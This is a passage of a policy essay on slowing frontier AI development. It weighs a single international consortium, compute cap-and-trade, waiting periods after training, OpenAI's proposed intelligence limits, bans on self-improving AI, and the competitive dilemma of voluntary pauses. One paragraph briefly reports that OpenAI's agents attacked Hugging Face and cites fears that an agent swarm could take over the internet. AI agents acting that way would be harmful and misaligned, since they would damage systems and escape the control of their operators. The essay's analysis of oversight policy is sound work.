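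A careful company outside the consortium would have to stop, however safe its methods were. But society would lose much less if the consortium developed the same medicines instead. Governments would no longer have to compare many applicants, and could put all their effort into making one developer competent and monitoring it. The consortium could also wait until its tests were finished, since no competitor would be about to overtake it.

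MAGIC does not fit the argument that nobody can control a superintelligence, because then the consortium would fail too. It makes more sense if the main obstacles to control are haste and poor security. Even then, everyone would depend on one group's judgment. If its scientists chose a bad method, nobody outside could build a comparable model to demonstrate a better one.

The people who ran the consortium might also become extremely powerful. Howard's objection to licensing, that it would leave the strongest models in a few hands, applies even more to a single project. OpenAI wants many companies to succeed, partly because competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Shared control by many states would make it harder for one government to seize the project, but the members would have to agree on who appointed its directors and who could switch its models off.

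In 1946, the United States proposed a similar arrangement, the Baruch Plan, in which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. China might have the same doubts about a consortium that began with American models.

### Selling the right to train

Another way to limit training is to fix total computation and let developers buy and sell shares of it. Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for AI modeled on emissions trading. An authority would give each company an annual allowance, perhaps a fixed fraction of its past use, and penalize companies that exceed it. Companies could sell any allowance they don't need. They designed the system to make the everyday running of models more efficient, which would cut emissions and help smaller companies.

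Using a market in allowances to make training safer would cause a problem that carbon markets don't have. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it, so the authority can let the highest bidder emit it, but a training run is more dangerous when the developer is careless. Suppose a government auctions five allowances, each for one run, to the ten hypothetical developers. A careful developer would earn 10 from its run, while a careless one would earn 12 because it also serves customers the careful ones turn away. The two careless developers would therefore outbid the careful ones, who would get the remaining three allowances. If a disaster would do harm of 2,000, society would on average gain 24 from the careful runs and lose 60 from the careless ones, a net loss of 36. Handing out the five allowances by lottery would yield an average gain of 2.

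If every run were equally dangerous, as supporters of a universal limit argue, an auction would cause no such problem. If developers differ in risk, the authority could change who wins by also requiring a safety deposit. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that a company might get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set time. The punitive damages example used accident rates of 2.1 percent for a careful developer and 42 percent for a careless one. At those rates, with a deposit of 20 and ignoring interest, the careful developer expects to lose 0.42 and would pay up to 9.58 for an allowance. The careless one expects to lose 8.4 and would pay only 3.6. As with punitive damages, a developer who sincerely underestimates his own risk would still act as if he were careful.

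### Slowing everyone by less

In the summer of 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI research across the industry. They wanted the option to slow down later, but did not ask for a ban or an immediate slowdown. thezvi reprints their letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

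Tim Fist and Saif Khan, policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, examined that request. They weren't sure that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks, so they looked for preparations that governments would not regret if the danger turned out to be small. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, sets five criteria. A policy should target only development that could do serious and irreversible harm. It should delay the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and it should have few drawbacks, or clearly help, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. It should not systematically put more cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage. It should also not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

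If a slowdown became necessary, Fist and colleagues would have governments define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. Companies past that point would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Careful developers would temporarily lose one kind of research but keep the rest of their business. Fist and colleagues also worry that an angry public could force through badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on data centers. Their concern seems reasonable, since voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers in November 2026, by Crowell & Moring's count.

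Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12 because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first get the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with countries such as China. He favored checkpoints over an open-ended pause, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. A model that reached a defined level of ability could not advance until its developer showed evidence of certain safety properties.

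On November 30 Amodei outlined a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Lawmakers could slow the frontier by limiting the computation companies use to make models more capable, or by blocking models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved too. Amodei prefers to block models by ability, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A careful developer could then continue by meeting the safety conditions, as it could under a good license, whereas a fixed limit on computation would stop it regardless of any evidence that its models were safe.

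His speed limit would treat every developer alike. For 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model, a company could use it for safety research but not to make future models more capable. This waiting period does much better than MIRI's limit on most of the Institute for Progress's criteria.

| Criterion | MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only seriously dangerous work | No, unless nearly every run above the limit is dangerous | Largely, since it covers only frontier models used to improve AI |
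| Lets existing AI spread | Yes | Yes |
| Costs little if the danger is small | No | Probably |
| Does not penalize the cautious | Yes, if every country complies | Within the United States, but not against countries without the rule |
| Hard to misuse | Doubtful, since it puts chips and research under international control | Depends on the agency, which could extend the wait |

The shorter wait may also achieve much less. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop instead. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would then add 84 days in total. The proposed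 law would add 12 to 18 months, about as much extra time as Amodei says he wants.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

OpenAI's leaders replied within hours of Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Developers would also have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each of a series of capability levels.

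One reason for a universal limit applies even if developers are careful and competent. If the rule is meant to keep people in charge of their own future, it may need to prevent even a well-behaved superintelligence. People who would gladly let a benevolent system make decisions for them will still think the rule is too broad.

OpenAI would measure intelligence mainly by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity is a closer measure of what a model can do than the amount of computation used to train it, and it would register gains from better training methods, but it does not directly measure how dangerous the model is. Companies also calculate it in different ways, as Pachocki acknowledged, so a regulator would have to specify the texts and the method before comparing scores. OpenAI did not say what role the government would have or what would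 happen to a company that exceeded a limit.

### Bans on AI that improves itself

Some American politicians want to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, would prohibit it along with superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of it until the government has safeguards in place. He would also make it a crime for company employees to deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards.

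These proposals could affect very different numbers of developers, depending on how lawmakers write them. No model can yet build its successor without human help, according to Amodei in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, so a ban on fully automated self-improvement would stop nobody today. But AI already does much of that work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help was a large part of the reason for the speedup. A ban on AI assistance in AI research would therefore disrupt every frontier developer.

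A ban on models *capable* of self-improvement would reach further still. A model that could design its successor would presumably also be good at writing software for hospitals and banks, which would lose access to it even though they had no interest in building AI. A ban on using such models to improve other models would not affect these customers, but officials would have to monitor how developers use the models internally, because an engineer could use the same model to fix a security flaw and to speed up training.

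### When only the cautious stop

Companies that slow down alone may lose ground to those that don't. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety, "at a real competitive cost", as it later wrote. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month. In November, Anthropic delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, until January.

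Even a short pause may set a company back considerably. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. In October he wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). But these are the companies' own estimates, and neither has shown that a less careful competitor overtook it because of a pause. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, though index funds were also buying the stock that day.

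Outsiders can't easily check a pause. Tech Trenches, a critical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that the company released new versions of Fable and Mythos that same month. Anthropic will also decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to end the pause. A competitor that doubts the pause is real has less reason to match it.

Voluntary restraint sometimes spreads. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which other companies copy a responsible practice after job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise that day, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). But admitting evaluators restricts a company less than a pause would, and thezvi argues that neither company has given evaluators all the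 access it promised.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is named after a game theory problem in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead and needs four months to make its next model safe. If it waits alone, its careless competitor finishes a month before it, with a more dangerous model. If a law makes both wait four months, the careful developer can finish the safety work and keep its lead. This is the main competitive argument for binding everyone, and it explains why companies that could pause on their own are asking for a law.

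The argument makes it harder to exempt careful developers. An exempted company would keep advancing, which would give its competitors more reason to evade the rule or seek their own exemptions. Amodei says that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so even a careful developer's safe run can push others to move faster. Exemptions would be even harder to include in a treaty, because China would probably see one for a careful American company as one for Americans in general.

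The danger from careless developers is a reason to stop them. It justifies stopping a careful developer too only if that developer's progress would push the others forward, or if officials cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. If officials can tell them apart, a safety test for every developer would let the careful one through first and turn its caution into a commercial advantage. But the leading companies would have the most money to spend on passing the test and the most influence over how officials wrote it. Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for years, and their case would be stronger if only the largest companies could afford to pass.
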